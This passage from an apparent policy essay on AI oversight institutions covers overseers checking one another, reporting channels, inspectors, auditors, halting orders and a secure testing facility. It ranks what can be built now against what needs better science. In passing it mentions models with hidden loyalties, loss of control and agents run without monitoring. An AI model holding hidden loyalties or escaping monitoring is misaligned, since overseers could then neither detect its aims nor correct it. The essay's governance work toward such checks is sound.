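Every new overseer also needs watching. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that "there is no last checker, only the next one", and propose requiring the overseer to publish its funding, decisions and mistakes.

The bodies can also check each other. Courts would review halting orders, the incident investigator would examine what inspectors missed, and a second auditor would repeat part of the first one's work. The legislature would control budgets but not individual cases. Overseers could still protect one another, particularly if they moved between the same few jobs, so all of them should have fixed terms and waiting periods between jobs. None of them should be allowed to direct AI development.

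### What to build first

Reporting channels need only legal protection and a trusted recipient. Developers could also publish the names of the people who can stop a model, which Rosenbacke and colleagues say a company could do alone within a week. Khan considers transparency reports the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice, because companies and legislators have already written templates. Inspectors could start under contracts like those METR has used while legislators work to give them permanent rights of access.

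An incident investigator could begin work as soon as it had the power to demand logs and question witnesses. Assigned auditors could start with factual questions, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or left monitoring switched on. A regulator could also base its first halting orders on facts it can establish without measuring a model's intelligence, such as a company refusing inspectors entry or running agents without monitoring. Governments should also start on the secure testing facility early. The Federation of American Scientists would begin procurement within six months but does not expect construction to start until the second year.

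Other parts must wait for better science. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself, so a legal limit on either would be hard to enforce. Auditors also cannot yet certify that a model has no hidden loyalties. A legislature could create the halting body now and let it add these grounds for halting later, once outside researchers had tested the methods and the public had been able to comment. Countries could likewise start by counting chips and data centres, and add limits on what models can do once inspectors can check them.
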